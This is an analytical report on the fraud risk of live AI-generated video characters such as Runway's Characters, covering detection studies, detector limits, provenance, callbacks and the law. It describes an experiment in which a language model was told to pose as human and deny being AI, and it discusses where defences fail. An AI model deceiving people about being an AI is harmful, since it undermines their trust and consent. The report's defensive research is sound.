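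Generating a whole person from one photograph would also make impersonation easier to organise. A face swap needs a performer with suitable hair, build and surroundings, but the operator of a generated person can be any age or sex and needs only a convincing voice, which existing software can supply. One operator could also appear as several people in turn. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle, since Runway halved the number of chips Characters needs and some research models run on a single desktop graphics card.

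The price of a call would not deter many criminals either. At Runway's list price of about $12 an hour, a thousand half-hour calls would cost about $6,000, while the average loss in IC3's AI-linked complaints was about $40,000. A fraudster who succeeded once in a thousand calls would make a large profit, unless Runway's restrictions on impersonation stopped the calls first.

A criminal using more convincing calls can still earn less if each call takes longer to prepare. Takings are roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average sum stolen. In an invented example, a gang makes 200 phone calls a week, succeeds in 1 percent of them and gets $20,000 each time, for a total of $40,000 a week. If live video doubled the success rate but took so much preparation that the gang could make only 80 calls, it would earn $32,000. If software also ran the conversations,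 so that the gang could still make 200 calls, it would earn $80,000. The danger depends heavily on how much human work each call needs. Software can also run ordinary voice calls, so some of the increase could happen without any video.

The recorded cases suggest that live generated video was not yet an important cause of losses in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027. Big frauds often become public long after they happen. Reuters reported the February theft from Fideuram in late September, and prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 over a scheme that began in 2024. Criminals who adopted a new tool in spring 2026 might easily remain unknown in December.

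Case reports are also poor evidence of how often people believe a live deepfake, because they come from people who were deceived. A man who noticed something odd about a woman's face and ended the call is unlikely to appear in the police's total. Measuring how often people are fooled requires an experiment that also counts those who were not.

### Runway's technology in the known cases

None of the published accounts of these frauds mentions Runway. The Arup theft, the Hong Kong romance ring, the Singapore finance director's call and the Fideuram theft took place before Runway launched Characters on 9 March 2026 and showed its faster model at GTC. The fake meeting with Singapore's prime minister came to light after both events, but police evidence indicates that the fraudsters used recordings. McDowell's discussion of impersonation gives only hypothetical examples.

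Runway's older tools are harder to rule out because investigators seldom name the software used. Anyone can make a recorded fake with an ordinary video-clip model and leave no obvious sign of which company's model it was. The American indictment covers calls up to 2026. The tools used in those calls are still unknown, and there is no evidence that they included Runway's.

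## Experiments on whether people can recognise a synthetic person

Experiments can measure both how often people recognise a synthetic person and how often they mistake a real person for a synthetic one. Most use short recorded clips, however, so participants cannot ask the person on screen questions.

### Recorded clips up to 2024

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. In the preprint, *As good as chance*, people judged videos correctly 57.3 percent of the time on average, with an uncertainty range of 47.8 to 66.6 percent. The researchers described this as no better than chance because the range includes 50 percent, the expected result of guessing. But the range is equally compatible with people being right about two times in three.

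Across video, images, sound and text, participants recognised only about 39 percent of the fakes. Their main error was mistaking fakes for real, as several later studies also found. The researchers finished collecting papers in October 2024, so their average is weak evidence about video models released since.

### Runway's test of Gen-4.5

On 22 January 2026, two months before GTC, Runway's *The Turing Reel* reported a test of 1,043 people. Each watched 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten from Gen-4.5, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or generated. The real clips came from the stock-footage library Filmpac and showed faces, moving bodies, animals, nature and cities. Gen-4.5 generated its clips from the first frame of each source video. Participants were right 57.1 percent of the time overall, 58.0 percent for real clips and 56.1 percent for generated ones.

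Runway's headline was that fewer than one person in ten could tell the difference. The company had set a pass mark of 15 correct answers out of 20, which 99 people (9.5 percent) reached. This is a demanding mark for such a short test. Suppose every participant had exactly a 57.1 percent chance of judging each clip correctly. The probability of passing would be

P = Σ C(20, k) · 0.571ᵏ · 0.429²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.08, for k from 15 to 20

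where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get k of the 20 clips right. About 8 percent would pass although nobody was better than anybody else, which is close to what Runway observed. Someone who could judge 70 percent of such clips correctly would still fail more often than not. The average is more informative. Over nearly 21,000 judgments, 57.1 percent is clearly better than guessing, though not by much.

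Runway had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model, and it described the output of leading models as "virtually indistinguishable from real video". It generated each clip only once and did not replace bad ones, which makes the test much fairer than a promotional reel. But Runway chose the source videos, and polished stock footage can look artificial. Participants mistook 42 percent of the real clips for AI. Gen-4.5 also started from a real first frame, which supplied the face, room and lighting, so it had to add only five seconds of movement.

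Clips of people were the easiest to judge, with 58 to 65 percent accuracy, compared with 45 to 47 percent for animals and architecture. Runway co-founder Anastasis Germanidis suggested that uncanny details are most noticeable in videos of people, according to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*. This makes it harder to impersonate a caller.

### Independent tests in 2026

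Independent researchers have found similar averages with other current models. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 generated ones, made with Google's Veo 3 and two other models. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which three reviewers judged each of 17,850 videos. Reviewers could answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct.

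Other experiments used older or simpler fakes, often face swaps. In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips from a collection published in 2020. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged four videos each. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (2026), Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian tested two groups of 100 people. One group judged clips from a standard benchmark, and the other judged home videos that volunteers had recorded on their phones, half of them altered with publicly available face-swapping tools.

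| Study | Type of fake | Fakes recognised | Real videos recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5 clips | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips from three current models | – | – | 60% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Generated crisis footage | 60% | 72% | – |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Older altered faces | 50% | 75% | 63% |
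| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, benchmark | Mixed deepfakes | – | – | 74% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, phone videos | Face swaps | – | – | 78% |

The spread in the last column probably reflects differences in the fakes more than differences in the viewers. A percentage from one collection of clips doesn't measure human ability in general. Still, the two independent tests of current models support Runway's claim that people have great difficulty recognising short generated clips.

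More encouragingly, people did at least as well with home phone recordings as with the more professional clips, even though a shaky, badly lit picture could hide the faults of a face swap. Combining the judgments of about six people per video raised accuracy to 89 percent on the benchmark and 93 percent on the phone videos, so an employee who is unsure about a caller could benefit from asking colleagues to look too.

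In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants made more mistakes with fake videos than with real ones, but were equally confident about both.

### Conversations with generated characters

Experiments with live conversation are much rarer. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes the one closest to the situation feared after GTC. The researchers recruited 200 people for video calls of at least ten minutes and did not tell them that they would be talking to a generated character. The characters came from Tavus and HeyGen, which sell products similar to Runway Characters. A language model supplied the words and was instructed to pose as a human and never admit to being AI. Depending on the group, participants had a friendly chat, sat a mock interview for a teaching job, planned a birthday party or helped to make up a story.

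Afterwards the researchers revealed the truth and asked participants how long they had taken to realise it. Most (80.5 percent) said less than ten seconds, and another 13 percent said 10 to 30 seconds. Only two people said they had never realised.

These answers probably make people look more perceptive than they were, because someone who has just learned the truth can easily feel that they knew it all along. One participant chose "over 5 minutes" but then wrote that the movement of the mouth and face had given the character away from the beginning. Nobody talked to a human, so the study also could not measure how many participants would have mistaken a real stranger on a bad connection for AI. The researchers excluded 63 of their 263 usable recordings, some because participants had shared personal details. Those participants may have been more trusting than the rest. A stronger experiment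 would connect some participants to a human and others to a character, then ask all of them who they thought they were talking to before revealing anything.

The most common clues were unnatural movement (18 percent), the tone and pattern of the voice (16 percent) and facial expressions (11 percent). Almost as many participants mentioned a suspiciously perfect appearance. Participants gave the conversation the largest share of "very realistic" ratings and the picture the largest share of unrealistic ones. The conversation ratings fit the evidence from text-only tests, where some recent systems match or exceed humans at seeming human, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026).

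A live face swap might be harder to recognise than a fully generated character because it keeps a real performer's movements and timing, but Barrington and colleagues did not test face swaps.

McDowell cited no test results in March for the remark that few people would yet take a Character for a real person, but the later experiment supports it, at least for competing products and strangers' faces. It is also compatible with Runway's claim about Gen-4.5 two months earlier, because a clip model has to produce five good seconds from a real picture, while a character has to move, speak and listen convincingly for minutes.

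Fraud is a concern even if few people are fooled. If 1 percent of people never notice that a character is synthetic, a criminal who calls 1,000 strangers will find about ten who believe it is real, although not all of them will send money. With only 200 participants in the experiment, the true share could easily be as high as 3 percent. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with newer characters to test McDowell's prediction of rapid change. Barrington and colleagues intend their recordings as a benchmark for such comparisons.

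### Why a real call is different

In a live call, unlike a recording, people can test the caller by asking an unexpected question, requesting a particular movement or talking until the picture drifts. But these tests help only people who already have some reason for suspicion. In the Berkeley and Stanford experiment, the character spoke first, and the suggested greeting for the friendly chat would have lasted more than 20 seconds at the characters' average speed. If most participants really did realise within ten seconds that the character was synthetic, they did so before asking anything.

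Participants in clip tests also have an easier task in some ways, because they know that some of the videos are fake and have nothing to do but look for faults. A finance employee who thinks the chief executive is waiting for a transfer is concentrating on the transfer, and a grandparent who sees a frightened relative is thinking about how to help. Clip tests therefore measure whether people can spot a fake when they are looking for one, which may be very different from whether they would think to look.

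Most experiments use strangers, but a fraudster may imitate someone the victim knows, and that familiarity can make the fake easier or harder to detect. Knowing a person well should make odd behaviour easier to notice, but many victims know their chief executive only slightly. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, a study based on interviews with victims of deepfake fraud, people were more likely to believe impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and less likely to check them.

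*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two online experiments with 2,000 participants in total. In a simulated video call, each participant watched six recordings of people telling true or false stories. Some speakers appeared as filmed, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and some appeared as animated avatars. Participants trusted the altered speakers less and were less confident in their own judgments, but they detected lies equally well in all versions and were no more likely to accuse the altered speakers of lying.

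The avatars were obviously artificial, so the experiments did not measure whether people can recognise a deepfake. But they suggest how a victim might explain a strange-looking face. Video-call programs now offer skin smoothing, replacement backgrounds and corrected eye contact as ordinary features, so the victim might assume that a caller whose face looks too perfect has switched them on.

### How long a pause people accept

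Stivers and colleagues (2009) found that the gap between speakers in conversation is typically about 200 milliseconds, and Barrington and colleagues cite about 250 milliseconds for English. People can reply this quickly because they begin preparing their answer before the other person has finished. In the session Runway described in May, Runway Characters took 1.75 seconds at the server to respond, mostly because of its voice software.

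Faster video removes only a small part of this delay. If the video system needed 100 milliseconds instead of 567, an automatic character would still take about 1.7 seconds to answer over the internet. The saving matters much more if a human operator does the talking. The estimates below use Runway's figures for software and network delay. They assume that a human takes 250 milliseconds to respond and that the figure from GTC covers all the video processing.

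| Who replies | Approximate pause heard by the other person |
|---|---|
| A real person on an ordinary video call | 0.65 seconds |
| A human operator with video as fast as the March model's | 0.75 seconds |
| A human operator with video as fast as Characters' | 1.2 seconds |
| Software with video as fast as the March model's | 1.7 seconds |
| Software with Characters' video | 2.2 seconds |

If a person operated the character, a video model as fast as the one at GTC would add only a tenth of a second to the pauses of a normal call, which would be very hard to notice. An automatic character would need to listen and answer much faster for its timing to be natural, and Runway calls the voice software the biggest opportunity for improvement.

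It is less clear how much an unnatural pause matters. The characters that Barrington and colleagues tested took 3.79 seconds to respond on average, and once almost 37 seconds, but timing accounted for only 6.6 percent of the clues participants mentioned. This low share may not mean that people tolerate pauses, because those who recognised the character as synthetic during its greeting didn't need to wait for a slow answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a long pause would reveal that a character with a perfect face and voice is synthetic.

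One of the two participants who never noticed said that glitches early in the call had distracted them from the possibility that they were talking to an AI. A single comment is weak evidence, but a criminal could deliberately use technical trouble as an excuse, as the North Korean hackers did when they blamed the sound for their recordings' silence. Researchers could measure the effect by varying the pause while keeping the character the same, and asking participants whether they blamed the connection.

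People seem to notice a mismatch between sound and picture more readily than a pause before a character speaks. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed people a seven-minute lecture about viruses. When the sound lagged one second behind the picture, 41 percent said someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 10 percent of those who saw the original. But viewers did not find the lagging version significantly less credible. People may accept a long pause before a character speaks, but its lips have to stay in time with its voice once it starts.

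### Training, warnings and distrust of real video

Feedback can improve detection a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 clips from each of two older collections and told them after every answer whether the clip was real. When the participants then judged the same clips in a different order, their accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent on one collection and from 59.5 to 68.2 percent on the other. They recognised more of the fakes without mistaking more of the real videos for fakes.

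This is an upper estimate of what participants had learned, because they could have remembered some of the answers. The study had no group that saw the clips twice without feedback, and it didn't test participants on new videos. Even so, participants changed their minds about roughly three clips in ten, sometimes from right to wrong. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, which could be dangerous if training made them more willing to rely on their own eyes.

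Other attempts to improve detection have had similarly modest results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, experiments with feedback, AI assistance or exaggerated deepfakes averaged 65 percent. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62 percent for experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces. Examples helped even less with synthetic voices. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* reports that listeners who first heard some fakes would rank a fake as more suspicious than a real recording 75.5 percent of the time, versus 73.8 percent for listeners who had heard none.

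A general warning may do little to help people spot a fake. PsyPost reported on an experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues with 1,093 people in Britain, who had limited success even when they knew that at least one video was altered. PsyPost also covered a study of fake videos of politicians, in which media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Fraud depends on belief rather than on lasting impressions, because an employee who knows that the chief executive on the screen is fake won't transfer the money.

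Greater suspicion can also make people doubt real video calls, and almost all video calls are real. In one of Wegmann and colleagues' experiments, 14 percent of viewers who had received no warning about deepfakes thought someone had altered an untouched video, and another 39 percent were unsure. Being asked the question may have made some of them suspicious.

If an office received 1,000 video calls, one of them fake, and its staff were as accurate as the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, they would have a 72 percent chance of catching the impostor but would also suspect about 210 genuine callers. Staff who had to act on every suspicion would probably soon start ignoring them. Hashmi and colleagues' result suggests that training need not increase false alarms, but to be useful in an office it would have to reduce them to a small fraction of that number.

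## Tests of safeguards, and the rules that apply

People who try to catch every synthetic caller will also suspect many genuine ones. Software could in principle do better than people, and companies sell detectors for video calls, but detectors' good results so far have mostly been on old laboratory fakes.

### Detectors on recorded video

A detector is usually a neural network trained on examples of real and fake video. It gives each new video a suspicion score, and its operator chooses the score above which a video is flagged as fake. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector reaches 100 percent.

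*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated. Three freely available detectors did far worse on these videos than on the collections their developers had used. The best commercial detector classified 78 percent of the videos correctly, and the researchers estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90 percent right. People often submitted a clip because they couldn't judge it themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes.

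In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by making the fakes themselves. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking and used seven recent video models, not including Gen-4.5, to generate 2,420 matching fakes. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a collection published in 2019. One had an AUC of 57 percent on clips from open models and only 35 percent on clips from commercial ones, so it tended to rate the commercial fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

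*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection tools on 173 political videos from social media. Most of the videos were fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have been right 81.5 percent of the time. The three commercial video tools were right 77, 75 and 45 percent of the time. Several detector companies advertise accuracy above 98 percent.

| Test | Video detectors | AUC on older collections | AUC on newer or real-world video |
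|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | 3 free detectors | 87–96% | 50–63% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 9 academic detectors | 76–94% | 44–70% |
| Lin and colleagues | 12 academic detectors | – | 55–74% |

When Chandra and colleagues retrained the best free detector on part of their own collection, its AUC on the rest rose from 63 to 82 percent. But its developers would have to repeat this for each new generator, and they would first need examples of that generator's output.

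Making a detector more sensitive also increases false alarms. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) describes tests on genuine smartphone photos. With alarm thresholds suited to older fakes, several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11 percent of the photos. After the researchers reset the thresholds for modern fakes, the same detectors flagged between 17 and 91 percent. The exact rates may not apply to video, since the tests used still photos.

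### Detectors on live calls

Researchers have studied live calls much less. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none that dealt mainly with live fakes. None of the 13 widely used benchmarks tested streaming video. The search covered security conferences poorly, so a few papers on live fakes probably exist.

In the most relevant test, Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on recordings of the 200 video calls between people and generated characters. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real people. The best video detector had a rate of 33 percent, the best audio detector 23 percent and the best text detector 8 percent.

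The text detector checked the transcript for sentences written by a language model, so it would not help if a human operator supplied the words. It did worse with characters from the second of the two companies in the experiment, with an equal error rate of 23 percent. The best audio detector had an AUC of 85 percent on one company's characters but was right only 60 percent of the time at its standard threshold, so a customer who installed it without adjusting it would have got little benefit.

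Video-call software makes deepfakes harder to detect. Martin Steinebach, a researcher quoted in Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences*, says compression removes many of the small picture faults that earlier detectors relied on. Picture quality also changes with the network, and background blur alters genuine video. Steinebach's team trained its own detector on material with simulated call faults. The program runs on a powerful laptop, analyses sound and picture during a call, and displays the probability of a deepfake. It is still a proof of concept, and Fraunhofer's account gives no accuracy figure.

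Another approach uses information that exists only in a call. People usually look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking. In a one-to-one call, the caller's screen largely shows the recipient's own video, so the detector can estimate where on that picture the caller is looking. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, recorded 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes and then swapped their faces with two programs, one that made the gaze wander more than it naturally would and one that made it wander less. The detector was right 82 percent of the time.

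That is a promising result for a method that doesn't depend on faults in individual pixels. But the researchers saved the volunteers' videos on their computers, before a call service could compress them. They also tested only face swaps. A character generated from a still picture has no operator's eyes to copy, so its gaze might be easier to recognise as false.

Companies already sell live deepfake detection. Biometric Update's *GetReal Security broadens its real-time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex* reports that GetReal offers a detector for these two major meeting programs. The company claims that its customers can identify an impostor within seconds, but that speed is useful only if the detector is usually accurate.

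### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

P(fake | alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of calls that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and the detector catches 95 percent of fakes and flags 1 percent of genuine calls. In a million calls there would be 100 fakes, of which it would catch 95. It would also flag 9,999 genuine calls. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, would be correct. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give almost the same figure, 0.9 percent, for the same share of attacks.

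No video detector in the Barrington experiment came close to this performance. A detector that misclassified 33 percent of fakes and 33 percent of genuine calls would catch 67 of the 100 fakes and flag about 330,000 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in 5,000 would be correct.

For half its alarms to be correct, the detector in the first example could flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,500. It would be easier to use the detector only where fraud is more likely. If 1 in 100 calls with an urgent request for money were fake, 49 percent of the same detector's alarms on those calls would be correct.

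A low share of correct alarms might still be acceptable if the alarms are quick to check. In the first example, staff would check about 106 alarms for every fake they caught. At five minutes each, that is roughly nine hours of work, which is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of $40,000, the average in the FBI's AI-linked complaints. However, it is hard to get people to keep taking alarms seriously after 99 false ones.

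The calculation also counts every synthetic caller as an impostor. Runway's characters can join meetings openly, as assistants or trainers, and a perfect detector of synthetic video would flag them too. As these characters become common, a company will need to know who a caller represents more than how the video was made.

### Asking the caller to do something

Services that verify identity online often ask a customer to turn their head or smile, because a recording can't follow an unexpected instruction and a live face swap may follow it badly. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps against current face-swapping software. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face. In each session, they sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions in random order.

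The researchers used a detector that had not been trained on output from either face-swapping program. Its AUC was 87.8 percent while the volunteers sat still and 98.8 percent averaged over the actions. Turning the head and combining two actions appeared to help most, while changing expression did not clearly help. One type of action did worse than sitting still against one of the programs, so the actions need retesting as the software changes.

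Part of the gain may have come from watching for longer, because the researchers compared several actions with only two seconds of stillness, not with an equally long period of stillness. The complete system also rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. With so few sessions, the true rejection rate could be from about 3 to 26 percent. A bank might accept that when a customer opens an account, but few people would put up with it in every meeting.

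Response time also helped distinguish genuine sessions from face-swapped ones, with an AUC of 73 percent when used alone. The system confirmed an action after a median of 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swapping programs. The extra delay included the time taken by the software that passed the altered picture to the browser, so other equipment could produce different times.

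A face swap copies its operator's movements, but a character generated from one picture needs another source of movement. In July, Runway's staff were still exploring how users might direct Characters through text. Asking such a character to turn sideways and raise one hand might therefore immediately reveal that it is generated. The woman in the GTC pictures did appear to follow instructions about her body, but typing even five words usually takes longer than the genuine volunteers needed to complete an action.

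Light can also help detect deepfakes in video calls. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) proposes displaying a pattern on the shared screen and looking for its reflection in the caller's eyes. An earlier method changed the screen's brightness and looked for the same change on the caller's face. Both methods rely on light from the screen reaching the caller, an effect that generated video has to imitate.

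*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines random changes in light with a moving target for the eyes. The protocol penalizes slow reactions as suspicious, and the penalty grows with the square of the extra delay. Faster video generation would weaken this test. If the software's delay fell from 300 milliseconds to 100, the penalty would fall to a ninth. Genuine callers also have network delays that vary from moment to moment, so a small extra delay is hard to notice.

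### Provenance records and watermarks

A recipient could check a record of where the video came from instead of looking for faults in it. The main standard for these provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a camera or program writes a record of how it made or edited a file, ties the record to the file mathematically, and signs it with a digital certificate. If someone later alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

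A valid signature does not prove that the content is true. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA guarantees only that software can detect changes to the record and certain parts of the file. Changes to parts that the record excludes can go unnoticed.

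A live stream raises a further problem, because there is no finished file to sign. One solution is to divide the video into short segments and sign each as it leaves the camera or model:

σᵢ = Sign(H(segment i), i, σᵢ₋₁)

H turns a segment into a short digital fingerprint, i is its place in the sequence, and σᵢ₋₁ is the signature on the previous segment. Including the previous signature lets the recipient notice a missing or rearranged segment. If segments last one second, the recipient must either wait up to a second for each signature or watch the pictures before checking them. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, cites a system that brings C2PA to live-streaming platforms and protects it with a security chip.

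Video calls normally drop any C2PA record attached to the original stream, because the meeting program takes plain pictures from a camera, or from software that behaves like one, and compresses them itself. The records also disappear in screenshots, re-encoded copies and most uploads.

A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture. The generator changes pixels slightly, in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can read. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests combining the two methods. A watermark holds little information, but it can link to a fuller signed record stored elsewhere. In a call, the watermark would have to survive strong compression, changes in picture size and missing frames, which can all happen within one minute on a poor connection.

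A recipient can learn almost nothing from a missing mark, since ordinary webcams don't sign their video and some generators don't mark theirs. Signed records could be more useful within one company, as proof that a caller is genuine. If every employee's laptop signed its camera's video and the meeting program preserved the signature, a missing signature on the finance director's video would be a good reason to stop and check.

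### Calling back

The simplest defence is for the recipient to end the call and phone the person on a number they already had. This works equally well against a face swap, a generated character or stolen webcam footage, because the recipient doesn't have to decide whether the video is fake and a criminal who controls it usually doesn't control the real person's phone. Steinebach recommends it even to users of the Fraunhofer detector, particularly when somebody suddenly requests a bank transfer during a meeting.

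Ho and colleagues explain that detecting a fake may not prevent a fraud, because the alarm may come after an employee has sent the money, or the employee may ignore it. They propose measuring how many attacks a defence stops before the victim acts and how many genuine conversations it leaves undisturbed. In their invented example, a fake chief executive asks for a secret transfer, skips the usual approval form and refuses to let the employee consult the finance director. Each of these is a warning sign even if the picture is perfect.

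The evidence for checks of this kind comes from individual cases. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked a question the real executive could have answered. They also describe a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. These cases show that checks can work but not how often, because nobody counts the employees who skip a required callback under pressure.

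A confirmation is worthless if the criminals choose who gives it. In the Fideuram theft, the chairman received confirmation from a supposed lawyer who was part of the fraud. The confirmation also has to come through an independent channel. The North Korean hackers had taken over their victims' messaging accounts, so a message to the same account would have reached the hackers. Calling back can't help someone who has only met a romantic partner online and has no other number for them, but calling an official's agency could expose someone posing as that official.

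A company can avoid relying on suspicion by requiring a call-back for every large or unusual payment. If a finance department handles 500 payments a week and 20 are above its limit, checking those 20 at five minutes each takes 100 minutes. Because the rule applies whether or not anyone has doubts, false alarms do not wear down the staff, and a genuine chief executive has no reason to feel accused. Requiring a second person to release the payment gives similar protection. In one of the American cases, a bank's back office stopped a transfer that a deceived employee had already authorised.

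### Runway's rules for Characters

Runway published its position on live impersonation in a post on 12 March 2026, about a week before the GTC demonstration. In it, McDowell writes that criminals might pose as bank officials or police officers and put more pressure on victims because the conversation seems live. The post is about Characters, not the faster model that Runway was about to show.

McDowell also notes that a live character's output reaches the user as the system makes it, so a company can't inspect it first as it can a finished clip. If a safety check took half a second, the user would see 12 frames before it finished. McDowell concludes that safety systems have to predict trouble instead of only reacting to it.

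This difficulty applies mainly to what a character says and does. The character's face comes from a picture that the customer uploads before the conversation starts, so Runway has time to check whether the customer may use it.

At launch, Runway banned characters depicting children, as well as public figures and protected fictional characters unless the customer had authorisation. It also restricted medical, legal and financial advice and imitations of therapy. Runway promised to monitor use, search for weaknesses and suspend users who broke the rules. A person who finds a character with their face can report it through a form.

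The disclosure rules are looser. Runway encourages customers to tell people when they are talking to an AI character and requires it "in some contexts", which the post does not list. The post doesn't mention a watermark or provenance record for the live video.

The larger gap is in protecting private people. Software can compare an uploaded picture with photographs of celebrities, but it can't tell whether an accountant or somebody's grandson has agreed to the use of their picture. These are the people a fraudster would most want to imitate. McDowell asks what verification Runway should require before someone makes a character of a real person, but does not describe any. Runway's product page tells users to upload an image, choose a voice or clone one from a sample, and start talking, but doesn't mention proof of consent.

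At launch, Runway let only customers of its developer platform make their own characters. Developer accounts and payment records make misuse easier to trace. But developers can also supply their own speech and language software and use Runway only for the picture. The safeguards on what a character says then depend largely on the developers.

Runway's account of its safeguards cites no outside test. In a useful test, independent testers would recruit volunteers and try to create characters from their photographs without submitting any evidence of consent, then do the same with pictures of public figures. They would report how many attempts Runway stopped, how quickly it acted on complaints, and how many properly authorised characters it refused. Until someone publishes such results, readers can't judge from Runway's rules alone how much misuse it prevents.

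### The European Union

The European Union has the most detailed disclosure rules of the three jurisdictions considered here. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. A regulation adopted shortly before that date postponed other parts of the Act but gave Article 50 only one extension. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. Three of the article's duties affect live synthetic video:

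| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* confirms that the later date applies only to marking. Runway launched Characters in March. If the product was on the European market before August, the duty to mark its output began this week. Businesses that use it to imitate a real person have had to disclose this since August. Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

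The rules can also cover invented people. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a deepfake must resemble something that exists or could exist, but its subject need not be a real, identifiable person. A business therefore can't avoid disclosure merely by inventing a realistic spokesperson.

On 10 June, the European Commission published a code of practice with practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* reports that, for live video, the first draft suggested a disclaimer at the start and an icon that stays on the screen. A permanent icon makes sense for a call, because someone who joins late will miss the disclaimer. DLA Piper adds that a commitment to make different companies' watermark detectors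 work together follows in February 2027. Meeting software could eventually use this to check for many companies' marks at once.

A fraudster who uses a deepfake breaks the disclosure rule as well as the criminal law, but someone trying to steal money will not add a label. The marking rule can still help if the fraudster uses an ordinary commercial product whose watermark survives the call, but it has no practical effect on video from a tool that adds no watermark. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* points out that it is unclear who else might be liable if a criminal removes the mark from a compliant product's output.

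### The United States

American federal law applies more directly to the fraudster than to the software company. The wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. The statute applies whether the criminal used a generator that marks its output, one that doesn't, or a human actor, although investigators still have to find the person responsible.

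The Federal Trade Commission has also had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies since April 2024. The rule lets it seek civil penalties and refunds. In February 2024 the commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover someone posing as a victim's grandchild, but it had not adopted the extension by the end of 2025.

Congress has passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It doesn't cover someone who impersonates an executive to request a bank transfer. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance, was still a bill at the end of 2025.

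States have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice or likeness. It can also apply to companies that offer software made mainly to produce unauthorised copies of particular people. A general product such as Characters would probably not fit that description, but a customer who copied someone without permission could still be liable.

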